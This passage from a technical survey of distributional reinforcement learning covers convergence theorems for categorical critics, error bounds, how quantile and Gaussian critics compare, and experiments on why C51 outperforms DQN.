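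Their first theorem concerns a fixed policy with finitely many states and actions. The critic's distributions converge with probability 1 to the fixed point of the projected operator under two conditions. The initial distributions must lie within the grid's range, and for every state and action the step sizes must have an infinite sum while their squares have a finite sum. The infinite sum lets the critic overcome poor initial estimates, and it requires the agent to keep visiting every state and action. The finite sum of squares makes the noise die away. A step size of 1/n at the nth visit satisfies both requirements, but a constant step size fails the second.

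The proof bounds the critic's estimates between two sequences. The upper sequence starts with all probability on the highest atom everywhere, and the lower one starts with all of it on the lowest atom. The projected operator preserves order, so an estimate with higher returns than another still has higher returns after both are updated. Repeated averaging with the operator's output moves the upper sequence down and the lower one up, and both converge to the fixed point. The critic's estimates eventually stay between them because the noise from single transitions averages to zero.

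C51 takes gradient steps on the KL divergence instead of using the mixture update, and Rowland and colleagues left open in 2018 whether those steps converge. The two updates can behave very differently. Suppose a critic gives an atom a probability of 0.001 and the target puts all its probability on that atom. A mixture update with α = 0.1 raises the critic's probability to about 0.1. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the softmax logits raises it to about 0.0012 at most, because changing the logits multiplies a small probability by a factor close to 1, while the mixture update adds to it directly.

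In *Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, Kastner, Rowland and colleagues (2025) proved convergence for a preconditioned version of the KL algorithm, which rescales the gradient before each step. They also derived the variance that remains in its estimates under different learning-rate schedules. Their proof covers only the modified algorithm, so C51's original update still has no convergence guarantee.

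### Why a changing policy can prevent convergence

An agent that improves its policy builds each target from the next action with the highest predicted mean return. The mean returns still converge, since the ordinary Bellman optimality operator contracts by a factor of γ. However, the distributions may fail to converge, because a tiny change in the means can switch the chosen action and replace the entire predicted distribution.

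Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2 with no reward. In state 2, a safe action ends the episode with a reward of 0, and a risky action ends it with a reward of 1.01 or −0.99, with equal probability. Two guesses differ only in the return they predict for the risky action. The first is correct and has a mean of 0.01. The second predicts 0.99 or −1.01 with equal probability, so its mean is −0.01. The two guesses are 0.02 apart in W₁.

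We now update both guesses with γ = 0.99. Under the first guess, the agent picks the risky action, so the prediction for state 1 is about 1.00 or −0.98. Under the second, it picks the safe action, so the prediction is 0 with certainty. These predictions are 0.99 apart, so one update multiplied the distance by about 50. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos used a two-state example like this to prove that the distributional optimality operator is not a contraction. They also showed that it may have no fixed point.

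The trouble in this example is temporary because the risky action is better by 0.01. Once the predicted means are accurate enough, the agent always picks that action, so it is in effect evaluating a fixed policy. Rowland and colleagues' second theorem relies on this argument. It keeps the earlier conditions and also assumes that the problem has only one optimal policy and that no moved value leaves the grid. The distributions then converge, and the action with the highest mean in each state is the optimal one. The proof requires the projection to preserve the mean, and Rowland and colleagues note that they could not give the same guarantee for a nearest-atom projection.

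An exact tie between actions can prevent convergence. If the risky action gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability, both actions have a mean of 0, and the choice between them depends on arbitrary details of the calculation. The prediction for state 1 can then flip forever between a certain 0 and a 50–50 gamble. This does not lower the agent's average reward, but the agent cannot use such a prediction to judge risk.

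Achab and colleagues produced this kind of instability in a problem with two states and two actions in which every policy is optimal. They used a discount of 1/2 and four atoms, at 0, 1.9, 2.1 and 10. They calculated every update exactly, so there was no sampling noise, but the categorical predictions still did not converge.

Their remedy is to keep only the randomness of the next transition and average over everything later. The one-step target for (s, a) places probability P(s′ | s, a) on the single value

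r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′).

Tied actions have the same Q, so the target is the same whichever one the agent picks. This one-step operator contracts by γ in every Wasserstein distance, even when the agent keeps improving its policy, and the projected version contracts by γ in W₁. The table-based algorithm converges without assuming a unique optimal policy. If the targets fit within the grid, the grid's errors also no longer build up, because the projected answer is the exact one-step answer projected once.

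Achab and colleagues report that the deep-learning version performed comparably to C51 on three Atari games over 10 million frames. They averaged only three runs, so the comparison could miss a moderate difference. The larger drawback is that the critic cannot show an accident risk that lies more than one transition ahead. In the example with the unequal actions, all the randomness is in the second step, so the one-step critic predicts 0.0099 for state 1 with certainty.

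Another approach is to make the policy converge. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses entropy regularisation, which gives the agent a bonus for acting at random. As the bonus shrinks to zero under a suitable schedule, the policy converges to a particular optimal policy that preserves diversity in its actions, and the return distributions converge too. In the tied example, a policy that always mixed the two actions in the same proportion would give state 1 a stable return distribution.

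### How far from the truth can the fixed point be?

For a fixed policy, Pythagoras's theorem gives an upper limit on the error. Let e² be the largest ℓ² between the settled distributions and the true ones. It is at most the sum of two parts. The first is the ℓ² between the truth and its own projection, which is at most Δz. The second is the ℓ² between that projection and the fixed point, which the contraction keeps below γe². So e² ≤ Δz + γe², and therefore

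e² ≤ Δz / (1 − γ).

Rowland and colleagues proved this for true returns that lie within the grid. If returns can fall up to δ outside it, with total probability at most q, the numerator grows by 2q²δ.

The bound shows that a finer grid eventually recovers the true distributions, but it is uninformative at the usual settings. With 51 atoms from −10 to 10 and γ = 0.99, it equals 0.4/0.01 = 40. Two cumulative distribution functions never differ by more than 1, so ℓ² is at most 20 on a range of length 20, and even a critic that predicted −10 when the return was always 10 would satisfy the bound.

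The arithmetic in the rest of this subsection is original and does not come from the paper. The first improvement to the bound uses the projection's averaging property. If a cumulative function rises from a to b between two atoms, its mean squared difference from its own average there is at most (b − a)²/4. The true distribution is then at most Δz/4 from its projection, and the bound falls from 40 to 10, which is still half the largest possible value.

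A better estimate comes from following the spread that splitting creates. Each split adds at most Δz²/4 to the variance (0.04 on C51's grid), because a value that lies a fraction f of the way between two atoms gains f(1 − f)Δz². When the agent carries the distribution back one step, discounting multiplies its variance by γ², and the next split adds more. If no value is clipped, the settled artificial variance v satisfies v ≤ γ²v + Δz²/4, so

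v ≤ Δz² / (4(1 − γ²)) = 0.04 / 0.0199 ≈ 2.01.

The standard deviation can therefore reach about 1.42, or three and a half grid spacings, even when the environment contains no randomness at all.

An environment whose reward alternates forever between 0.2 and −0.2 comes very close to this limit. The true return is always about 0.1 or −0.1, depending on which reward comes next. Near the middle of the grid, every atom moves to a point almost exactly halfway between two others, so each update adds nearly the full 0.04 to the variance. The critic settles on the correct mean but with a standard deviation of about 1.41.

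A constant reward does much less harm. If one state repeats forever with a reward of 0.002, the true return is 0.2, halfway between the atoms at 0 and 0.4. The critic converges to a probability of one half on each, with a standard deviation of only 0.2. Each update leaves most of the probability in place because it barely shifts the atoms near the true return.

The same reasoning also limits the total error when the environment is random, provided no moved value leaves the grid. A true return and a critic's prediction drawn from the same sequence of transitions differ only by the accumulated splitting errors, each of which averages to zero. Their root-mean-square difference is therefore at most 1.42, and so is W₁. The gap between two cumulative functions never exceeds 1, so squaring it never makes it larger, and ℓ² is at most W₁. This bounds the error at 1.42 instead of 40. In the alternating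 example, where the prediction is roughly bell-shaped, ℓ² is only about 0.33.

More atoms reduce the artificial spread in proportion to the spacing. Using n-step targets also reduces it, because γ² in the formula becomes γ^(2n). For a grid from −10 to 10 and γ = 0.99, the limits are:

| Atoms | Spacing | Largest artificial standard deviation, one-step targets | Largest artificial standard deviation, five-step targets |
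|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.4 | 1.42 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 201 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

An agent can ignore this spread if it uses only the mean, but not if it uses the tail of the distribution. A later section describes how the spread affects cost estimates.

### How many transitions does the critic need?

The 2018 theorems guarantee convergence but give no rate. *Statistical Efficiency of Distributional Temporal Difference Learning* (Peng, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) gives rates for an agent that can use a simulator to update every state at once. Most agents update states one at a time, in the order they visit them. *A Sharp Finite-Iteration Theory for Asynchronous Categorical Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) analyses the mixture update under these conditions, for a fixed policy and a table of distributions.

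They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and a grid from 0 to 1/(1 − γ). Let ρ be the share of updates that go to the least-visited state. When the agent draws its transitions independently, for example from a simulator, the number it needs for an error of ε grows as

1 / (ρ(1 − γ)²ε²) in Cramér distance, and 1 / (ρ(1 − γ)³ε²) in W₁,

leaving out constants and logarithms. With 100 equally visited states, γ = 0.99 and a W₁ error of 1, the second expression equals 100 million. At γ = 0.9 it is 100,000. The missing constants make these figures useless as forecasts, but the comparison shows how quickly a longer horizon raises the demand for data.

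Kaya and Hashemi also prove that no method can improve these rates by more than constant and logarithmic factors. They construct two problems, each with two states, that differ slightly in the probability of staying in one of the states. The return distributions are more than 2ε apart, yet any method needs many transitions to distinguish the problems. The W₁ rate also matches the best rate for learning the mean alone, so in the tabular setting the full distribution takes about as much data to learn, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

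Their Cramér rate improves on an earlier one by Peng and others from 2025, which grew as (1 − γ)^(−5/2). At γ = 0.99, the difference is a factor of ten. The improvement comes from bounding the noise more carefully. The variance of a single target can be of order 1/(1 − γ), but it cannot be that large at every step of a trajectory. Its discounted sum is also only of order 1/(1 − γ), which is a full factor of the horizon smaller than the simplest analysis gives by assuming the worst case at every step.

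When each transition starts where the last one ended, consecutive samples are related. Earlier analyses handled this by discarding some of the data or adding a variance-reduction step. Kaya and Hashemi's result holds for the standard algorithm, without either change. For small ε, the leading term keeps the same form, and a separate term, which does not grow as ε shrinks, accounts for the time it takes to reach rarely visited states.

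The step size is constant, so the error does not fall to zero. The squared error shrinks to a level that depends on the noise and is proportional to the step size. Halving the step size halves the squared error that remains, but roughly doubles the time it takes for the effect of the critic's starting guess to fade.

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the Cramér result assumes a grid of about 40,000 atoms and the W₁ result assumes about 4 million, whereas most users have 51. These numbers come largely from the loose bound Δz/(1 − γ), which Kaya and Hashemi also use. By the splitting calculation above, about 710 atoms would keep the grid's own contribution to W₁ below 0.5, the same level that their 4 million atoms guarantee. But their proof also relies on the fine grid to limit sampling noise, so 710 could not simply replace 4 million in their theorem.

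The contraction argument fails without discounting because √γ is then 1. This matters when a designer wants to limit total collisions in a run. For a run of H steps, the agent can keep a separate distribution for each number of steps remaining. The distribution for h steps depends only on the one for h − 1, and the return with no steps left is exactly 0, so errors disappear as updates work through the sequence. Kaya and Hashemi show that the leading terms keep the same form, with H replacing 1/(1 − γ). They also extend the analysis to several signals at once, which would let an agent learn the joint distribution of reward and cost, but the number of atoms needed grows exponentially with the number of signals.

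A table is impractical when a robot's sensors can produce millions of different states. With linear function approximation, the critic computes each distribution from a list of features of the state, using one set of weights for all states. *A Finite Sample Analysis of Distributional TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives convergence rates for a categorical algorithm of this type. The algorithm needs more transitions as the number of atoms grows, unless it is preconditioned. *Accelerated Distributional Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) adds variance reduction, and the leading term of the resulting rate matches the theoretical minimum for large samples. With these methods, a designer can refine the grid to reduce the artificial spread without collecting more data, although each update takes longer to compute.

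## When do quantiles or a Gaussian serve better than fixed categories?

A categorical critic needs a range of returns set before training, and its grid adds artificial spread to its predictions. A quantile critic avoids both problems by fixing the probabilities and learning the values. A Gaussian critic avoids them by learning only a mean and a standard deviation. Quantile and Gaussian critics are therefore useful when nobody knows how large the returns will be. However, either can badly misestimate a rare, severe accident, which is often the most important outcome for a cost critic to predict.

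### Fixed probabilities, learned values

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) presents QR-DQN, whose network outputs N values for each action, θ_1 to θ_N, each with probability 1/N. The algorithm picks the next action with the highest mean, as C51 does, and computes a target r + γθ_j from each of that action's values θ_j. It doesn't need to project the targets onto a grid because the values can lie anywhere.

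The N values closest to a given distribution in W₁ are its quantiles at the levels

τ_i = (2i − 1)/(2N).

With four values, these levels are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. To learn the quantile at level τ, the agent minimises an asymmetric loss. If u is the target minus the prediction, the loss is

ρ_τ(u) = τu when u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)|u| when u < 0.

Predictions that are too low therefore have weight τ, and predictions that are too high have weight 1 − τ. (The paper's prose swaps the two weights, but its formula is correct.)

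Suppose the observed returns are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the critic is learning the quantile at level 0.7.

| Prediction | Loss from returns above it | Loss from returns below it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 × (1 + 7) = 5.6 | 0.3 × (1 + 2) = 0.9 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 | 0.3 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 1.8 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 | 0.3 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 3.0 | 6.5 |

The best prediction is 4, which is the 0.7 quantile of the sample. Per unit of increase, raising the prediction lowers the loss by τ for every return above it and raises the loss by 1 − τ for every return below it. For a smooth distribution, these effects balance at the τ quantile, where a fraction τ of the returns lies below the prediction. The best prediction would still be 4 if the largest return were 1,000 instead of 10.

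The loss is an average over individual targets, so the agent can learn from one transition at a time without the bias of the sampled Wasserstein loss. Dabney and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed policy, the Bellman update followed by the quantile projection contracts by a factor of γ in the W_∞ distance, which is the largest gap between two distributions' quantiles at the same level.

The standard version of QR-DQN uses the quantile Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors smaller than κ, usually 1, and linear beyond that. Its minimiser is not exactly a quantile. In the example it moves from 4 to 3.8, which hardly matters. But if all the returns lie within κ of each other, the loss is an asymmetric squared error, and its minimiser is an expectile.

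The difference matters because the agent reuses its predictions as if they were possible returns. For example, if the return is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the quantiles at levels 0.25 and 0.75 are 0 and 1, but the expectiles are 0.25 and 0.75. If the agent treats those expectiles as returns, the next update gives 0.375 and 0.625, and the spread halves at every step. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues, 2019) reports this collapse in experiments. Its remedy is to find a set of returns whose expectiles match the learned ones and build the target from that set. This also greatly reduced the error of Huber quantiles on a chain of 15 states. A designer using the Huber loss should therefore still check the size of the rewards, even though the critic doesn't need a preset range of returns.

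### Implicit and truncated quantile critics

QR-DQN learns a fixed list of quantiles. An implicit quantile network takes the level τ as an extra input and outputs the return at that level, so it can produce any quantile. During training, the agent draws random levels for the prediction and the target and applies the quantile Huber loss to every pair. It estimates the mean return by averaging the outputs at several random levels. To estimate a cost's CVaR at level 0.1, it draws levels only between 0.9 and 1.

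*QUOTA* (2018) states that implicit networks further improve on QR-DQN's performance, and *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses them to model the returns of whole teams of agents. *Parameter-Efficient Distributional RL via Normalizing Flows and a Geometry-Aware Cramér Surrogate* (2025) argues that both kinds of quantile critic produce a limited set of points, which can look almost the same for a sharply peaked distribution and a flat one, though it acknowledges that its example is extreme.

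Truncated quantile critics address a different problem, overestimation. An actor is trained to choose actions with high predicted returns, so it tends to choose actions whose returns the critic overestimates. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) counters this by pooling the quantiles of several critics and dropping the highest ones before building the target. If one critic predicts 2, 4, 6 and 12 for the next state and another predicts 3, 5, 7 and 9, the pooled mean is 6. Dropping the top two values, 9 and 12, lowers the mean to 4.5. The agent then uses the six remaining values to build the target for every critic.

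The truncation also removes real high returns, so even perfect critics would underestimate returns. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the best number of values to drop differs between environments. For costs, dropping the highest values would hide danger, so a cautious agent would drop the lowest ones instead.

### Learning a mean and a variance

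A Gaussian critic outputs a mean Q and a standard deviation σ, and treats the return as bell-shaped. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FastDSAC*, use one to train simulated humanoid robots. Leaving out their bonus for random actions, the agent draws a return z′ from the next state's Gaussian, sets y = r + γz′, and minimises the average of

(y − Q)² / (2σ²) + log σ.

The minimum is where Q equals the average target and σ² equals the variance of the targets.

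Dividing by σ² can make training unstable. At σ = 0.1, an error of 1 produces a slope of −100 for the mean and −990 for the standard deviation. DSAC-T, the method on which FastDSAC builds, guards against this by replacing the random target for Q with its average, scaling the loss by the typical variance, and clipping the random targets used to learn σ. Xue and colleagues removed the clipping because it restricted the learned variance, and relied on large batches of data for stability.

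They also argue that dividing by the variance reduces overestimation, because the mean changes more slowly where the critic is uncertain. This may help in practice, but σ measures only randomness in the return, so it can be small even for an action the agent has rarely tried.

A Gaussian fits an all-or-nothing cost poorly. Under policy B from the first section, one run in ten costs 200 and the rest cost nothing. A Gaussian with the same mean (20) and standard deviation (60) assigns a 37% probability to costs below zero, which are impossible. Its CVaR is too low at level 0.1 (125 instead of 200) and too high at level 0.5 (68 instead of 40).

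### Which statistics can an agent learn exactly?

Bootstrapping means learning a state's prediction from the next state's prediction. Bellman's equation makes this possible for the mean. Rowland and colleagues call a set of statistics Bellman closed if the agent can compute a state's statistics exactly from the rewards, the discount and the same statistics of the next states.

The mean and variance together are Bellman closed. The agent can obtain the variance from the mean and the average squared return, which satisfies

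E[Z²] = E[r² + 2γrZ′ + γ²(Z′)²],

where Z′ is the return from the next state. The right-hand side needs only the average of Z′ and of its square. The same expansion works for the first K moments, the averages of Z, Z² and so on up to Z^K. Rowland and colleagues prove that, among statistics that are averages of some function of the return, these are essentially the only finite sets that are closed. A Gaussian critic can therefore learn the correct mean and variance of a return that isn't bell-shaped, at least when it stores them in a table and uses no deliberate bias.

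Quantiles are not closed. Suppose an agent is equally likely to reach state A, with a median return of 0, or state B, where the return is always 10. If A always gives 0, the overall median is 0. If A gives 0 with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.4, its median is still 0, but the overall median is 10. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) proves that storing additional statistics doesn't solve this problem. It also shows that the maximum and minimum are closed. For instance, the largest possible return is the largest value of r plus γ times the next state's maximum.

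CVaR on its own also fails, because the overall CVaR can't be computed from the CVaRs of the states that follow. If state A always costs 10, its CVaR at level 0.5 is 10. Its CVaR is the same if A costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. But if the agent is equally likely to reach A or a state with no cost, the overall CVaR at level 0.5 is 10 in the first case and 5 in the second.

The probabilities of a categorical critic are not closed either, so the grid causes errors even when the agent knows every transition probability. Adding enough atoms or quantiles makes the average error as small as desired. Rowland and colleagues bound this error by γ/(2(1 − γ)(K − 1)) for K atoms and 2R(5 − 2γ)/((1 − γ)²K) for K quantiles, when rewards lie between −R and R. Neither bound is informative at the usual settings. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the first is 0.99 for 51 atoms, although the statistics lie between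 0 and 1, and the second is 302 for 200 quantiles, although the returns span only 200.

### How the critics compare

| | Categorical | Quantile (QR-DQN) | Implicit quantile | Truncated quantile | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range needed in advance | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Mean preserved | Yes, if no value leaves the grid | Approximately | Approximately, with sampling noise | No, lowered on purpose | Yes, apart from deliberate bias |
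| Far tail | Keeps rare outcomes but clips those outside the grid | Can lose outcomes rarer than 1/(2N) | Depends on the levels drawn | Drops the highest values from the target | Always bell-shaped |
| Computing CVaR | Average the worst atoms, splitting the last if necessary | Average the worst values | Average over levels drawn from the tail | As for quantiles, but biased | Simple formula, correct only for a bell shape |
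| Stability of the loss | Slopes stay between −1 and 1 | Slopes are bounded | Slopes are bounded | Slopes are bounded | Needs safeguards when σ is small |
| Compute | N outputs per action, about N steps for the projection | N outputs per action, N² pairs in the loss | Repeats the final layers for every level drawn | Several critics and a sort | Two outputs |

Errors in the estimated mean can change the agent's decisions. Rowland and colleagues built a small problem in which one action leads to an exponentially distributed reward with a mean of 1, and another to a mirror-image distribution with a mean of 0.85. A categorical critic with atoms at 0, 1 and 2 clips both tails and estimates the means as 0.86 and 1.01, so it ranks the worse action higher. Three quantiles also give the wrong order, with estimates of 0.89 and 0.96. With 200 quantiles, the order is correct and the first estimate is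 too low by less than 0.2%.

Rare accidents are harder for a quantile critic. With 200 quantiles, the highest level is 0.9975. Suppose a robot has a 0.2% chance of an accident at every step, and an accident costs 200 and ends the run. Just before the last step, the cost is 0 with probability 0.998, so all 200 quantiles are 0. One step earlier, the target combines a 0.2% chance of an immediate accident with the critic's prediction of no later cost, so all the quantiles are 0 there too, and likewise at every earlier step. Over 1,000 steps the robot has an accident in about 86% of runs, yet a critic trained on one-step targets with the plain quantile loss predicts no cost at all. A categorical critic with atoms at 0 and 200 would get the probability right if there were no discounting. Targets that span ten steps would also help the quantile critic, because the chance of an accident within ten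 steps is about 2%.

Even when the quantile levels cover an accident, the critic may take a long time to learn its size, because the slope of the loss doesn't grow with the error. For policy B, the quantile at level 0.95 is 200. Suppose a table's prediction for this quantile starts at 0 and is updated with a step size of 0.1. It rises by 0.095 after an accident and falls by 0.005 after a safe run, so it gains 0.005 per run on average and needs about 40,000 runs to reach 200. With the same step size, the categorical mixture update would bring the accident's average predicted probability close to 0.1 within a few dozen runs. The count would differ for QR-DQN, which trains a neural network with an optimiser that rescales its steps.

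### What head-to-head experiments have found

The early evidence, now mainly of historical interest, favoured quantiles. Dabney and colleagues trained QR-DQN on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames per game and recorded the best score reached during training. Its median score was 211% of a human player's, compared with 178% for C51. They call this a 33% increase, but it is an increase of 33 percentage points, or about 19%. QR-DQN also used 200 values per action, while C51 used 51.

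Recent results on robot control are mixed. Xue and colleagues replaced their Gaussian critic with C51 on nine simulated tasks, leaving the actor and the rest of the training pipeline unchanged. The Gaussian version got more reward on all nine, and about twice as much on a hard balancing task. However, they were testing their own method, and most tasks had only three training runs per algorithm. C51's results on a basketball task also varied substantially with its range, and the narrower range worked best, so poorly chosen ranges may account for part of the gap. In the preliminary tests for D4PG, by contrast, categories had worked better than a mixture of Gaussians.

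Xue and colleagues' full agent took 22.3 hours to train over nine tasks, compared with 20.2 hours for FastTD3, which has a C51 critic. The two agents also have different actors, so the extra 10% is not due to the Gaussian critic alone.

In some tasks, learning a distribution brings no benefit. In *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained robots to make small corrections to a fixed, pretrained policy. They compared C51, quantile and truncated quantile critics with an ordinary critic on two difficult tasks, using eight runs for each. The ordinary critic learned at least as fast as the others early in training.

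Ma and colleagues suggest that the corrections mainly shift the mean, so the rest of the distribution adds little. They support this with a plot of predicted mean returns for 1,024 state-action pairs, in which the corrections shift the average by 0.27. But a plot of means can't show whether the distribution of returns for any one pair has an informative shape. These experiments also compare critics by reward or task success, so they don't establish which critic best predicts rare costs.

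*Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Osa and Harada, 2026) tries to remove the categorical critic's main disadvantage, its fixed range, by letting the agent learn the lower and upper limits during training. The method favours a narrow range for better resolution, and uses a Lagrange multiplier to widen it when too much of the target falls outside. It performed as well as a fixed range on most control tasks and better on several, especially those with humanoid robots.

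Their critic, HL-Gauss, is also categorical but learns only the mean. It smooths a single target, r + γQ, into a bell shape across the bins, so the width of its prediction doesn't describe the randomness of the return. The idea might also work for C51, but changing the range would move the atoms and change what the learned probabilities mean. Fixed categories remain popular. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports wide recent adoption of categorical critics, including in the agents SimbaV2 and BRC, and still uses C51's projection onto a fixed grid.

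## Why does learning the distribution help an agent that only maximises the average?

C51 learns a whole return distribution but uses only the mean to choose an action. On Atari games, it far outscored agents that learn just the mean, although those agents should choose equally well. According to later experiments, much of the advantage comes from C51's loss, which turns prediction into classification, though a few results don't fit that explanation.

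### The Atari results

In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos compared C51 with DQN and several of its successors on 57 games. They took each agent's best evaluation score during training and expressed it as a percentage of a human player's.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Games above human | Games above DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 79% | 24 | – |
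| DQN with prioritised replay and a "duelling" network | 592% | 172% | 39 | 44 |
| C51 | 701% | 178% | 40 | 50 |

C51's first published mean was 1010% of the human score, but some evaluation episodes in one game, Atlantis, had run past the standard 30-minute limit. Enforcing the limit cut C51's Atlantis score from 3.7 million points to 841,075, or from 22,824% to 5,199% of the human score. This correction alone lowered the mean over 57 games by 309 percentage points and left the median unchanged. C51's median was only six points above that of the strongest comparable agent, although C51 used neither of that agent's additions to DQN. QR-DQN passed C51's median within months, but the gap between C51 and plain DQN still needs an explanation.

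In the same paper, more atoms always gave higher scores on five games, and the 51-atom version beat DQN on all five. A version with a single output per action, equivalent to a grid of two atoms, still beat DQN on three of them. This version can store only a mean, so knowledge of the return's spread can't explain its gains.

The learned distributions were also often close to bell curves, although the games were deterministic. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos attribute this to diffusion from repeatedly discounting and projecting onto the grid, so part of what C51 learned was an artefact. Other features of the distributions reflected the games. In Space Invaders, the critic assigned a significant probability to a return of zero after actions that would fire the laser too early and lose the game. In Pong, it predicted two peaks because the exact timing of a reward depends on memory that the agent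 can't see.

"A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning" gives several possible reasons for C51's success. The classification loss may be easy to minimise, and predicting many probabilities may teach the network better features. A distribution may also be a steadier target when the policy keeps changing or when the agent can't distinguish two situations. The fixed range of returns might help too, but in the paper's experiments, clipping DQN's values in a similar way made DQN perform worse in most games.

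### When both critics learn the same averages

In *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019) gave an ordinary critic and a distributional critic the same initial means and the same transitions, then worked out when their means would stay equal.

When critics are stored in a table and the grid covers every possible return, the mean of the distributional critic stays equal to the ordinary critic's estimate, for the reason given in the section on convergence. Two agents that choose actions by these values behave identically. The distributional critic therefore can't give less noisy estimates of the mean or identify the best action sooner than the ordinary one.

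The result extends to some gradient updates. The mean of a distribution on the grid is

V_max − Δz Σ F(z_i),

where the sum runs over every atom except the highest. This is a linear function of the cumulative probabilities F(z_i). A gradient step on the squared Cramér distance moves each F(z_i) a fixed fraction of the way to its target, so it moves the mean by the same fraction. If the ordinary critic's step size is α, a step size of α/(2Δz) here makes the fraction α, and the ordinary update reappears. Lyle and colleagues proved a similar equivalence for critics that are linear in fixed features of the state, provided that the predicted probabilities add up to 1.

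The equivalence can fail if the agent takes the gradient with respect to the probabilities themselves, or if the critic is a non-linear function of its weights, as C51 is because of its softmax. The five-atom target from the earlier worked example has a mean of 2.53. One critic might put probability 0.2 on each atom from 0 to 4, while another puts 0.96 on atom 2 and 0.01 on each of the others. Both predict a mean of 2, so an ordinary critic would make the same correction in either case. A small gradient step of size η on the softmax outputs raises the first critic's mean by about 0.106η and the second's by about 0.0053η, a twentieth as much. C51 and an ordinary critic can therefore learn different means from identical data, but the mathematics doesn't determine which will learn better ones.

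Lyle and colleagues tested this on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and Acrobot, where it swings up a double pendulum. With fixed features, the ordinary critic learned faster than the distributional ones. When they reduced the CartPole features from 624 to 80, the ordinary critic could still do the task, but the distributional critics performed poorly.

The result reversed when a small neural network that learned its own features replaced the fixed ones. C51 generally learned faster than DQN, although both eventually reached the same level. A third critic, S51, also predicted a distribution on a grid but used the Cramér distance and no softmax. It performed poorly on CartPole and far worse than the others on Acrobot. These two tasks are small, but the results suggest that learning a distribution isn't enough by itself, and that C51's softmax and loss matter.

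### Classification without a return distribution

An agent can use C51's classification loss without passing return distributions back from each state to the one before it. It computes the ordinary target, y = r + γQ(s′, a′), and turns this single number into probabilities on the grid. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of doing this against C51 and the ordinary squared error.

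A two-hot target splits the probability between the two atoms on either side of y by C51's own rule, so the mean is exactly y. (The paper prints the two weights the wrong way round.) An HL-Gauss target instead centres a bell curve on y and gives each atom the area of the curve that lies within half a grid spacing of it:

p_i = Φ((z_i + Δz/2 − y)/σ) − Φ((z_i − Δz/2 − y)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The designer chooses the width σ. Farebrother and colleagues usually set it to 0.75Δz, which spreads the probability over about six atoms.

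In the five-atom example, y is 2.53. The three methods then give these targets, after rescaling the HL-Gauss probabilities to add up to 1:

| Atom | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C51 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Two-hot | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.003 | 0.082 | 0.401 | 0.420 | 0.094 |

Only the C51 row would change if the next state's returns became more variable around the same mean.

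Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN with each of the four losses on 60 Atari games, for 200 million frames per game. HL-Gauss scored highest, followed by C51, squared error and two-hot. They also trained agents on fixed datasets from 17 games. HL-Gauss again beat C51, and both beat squared error, whose performance declined as training continued. If the return distribution were the main source of C51's advantage, C51 should have beaten HL-Gauss. They conclude that the loss is perhaps more important than learning the distribution.

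Every agent in the comparison used the Adam optimiser, which earlier work had found to narrow the gap between ordinary and distributional agents. Some of C51's original lead over DQN may therefore have come from the optimiser.

Farebrother and colleagues tested which part of classification helps by keeping the softmax outputs but training their mean with squared error. The resulting critic did no better than an ordinary one, so the benefit depends on the cross-entropy loss. *RN-D* (2026) reports a similar test on actors that choose among discrete bins of actions. Most of their advantage disappeared when a squared-error objective replaced the classification objective on the same bins.

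Cross-entropy doesn't guarantee an improvement either, since two-hot uses it and did worse than squared error. Two-hot treats neighbouring atoms as unrelated categories, whereas HL-Gauss also gives credit for predictions that are nearly right. On 13 games, HL-Gauss beat two-hot across a wide range of σ, and the best σ stayed roughly the same, in units of return, when the number of atoms changed. There would be no reason to expect this if HL-Gauss worked only as ordinary label smoothing, which spreads some probability over other categories to reduce overfitting. Farebrother and colleagues infer that HL-Gauss benefits from the ordering of the atoms. They also note that several leading agents, including DreamerV3, had adopted two-hot targets without this kind of comparison.

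Two details complicate the conclusion about C51. Two-hot and HL-Gauss targets don't remove all the randomness, because y varies from one transition to the next and the cross-entropy loss fits the average of the resulting targets. Farebrother and colleagues point out that two-hot is the same method as the one-step distributional algorithm of Achab and colleagues, which keeps the randomness of the next transition. HL-Gauss also deliberately smooths its targets, unlike C51. A cleaner test would add the same smoothing to C51's targets, so that only the return distribution differed.

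### Noise, moving targets and learned features

The slope of the squared error grows in proportion to the error, so a target 100 units from the prediction produces a slope 100 times as steep as a target one unit away. With cross-entropy, the slope with respect to each logit (the input to the softmax) lies between −1 and 1. This bound could help when targets are noisy or keep changing, as they usually do in reinforcement learning.

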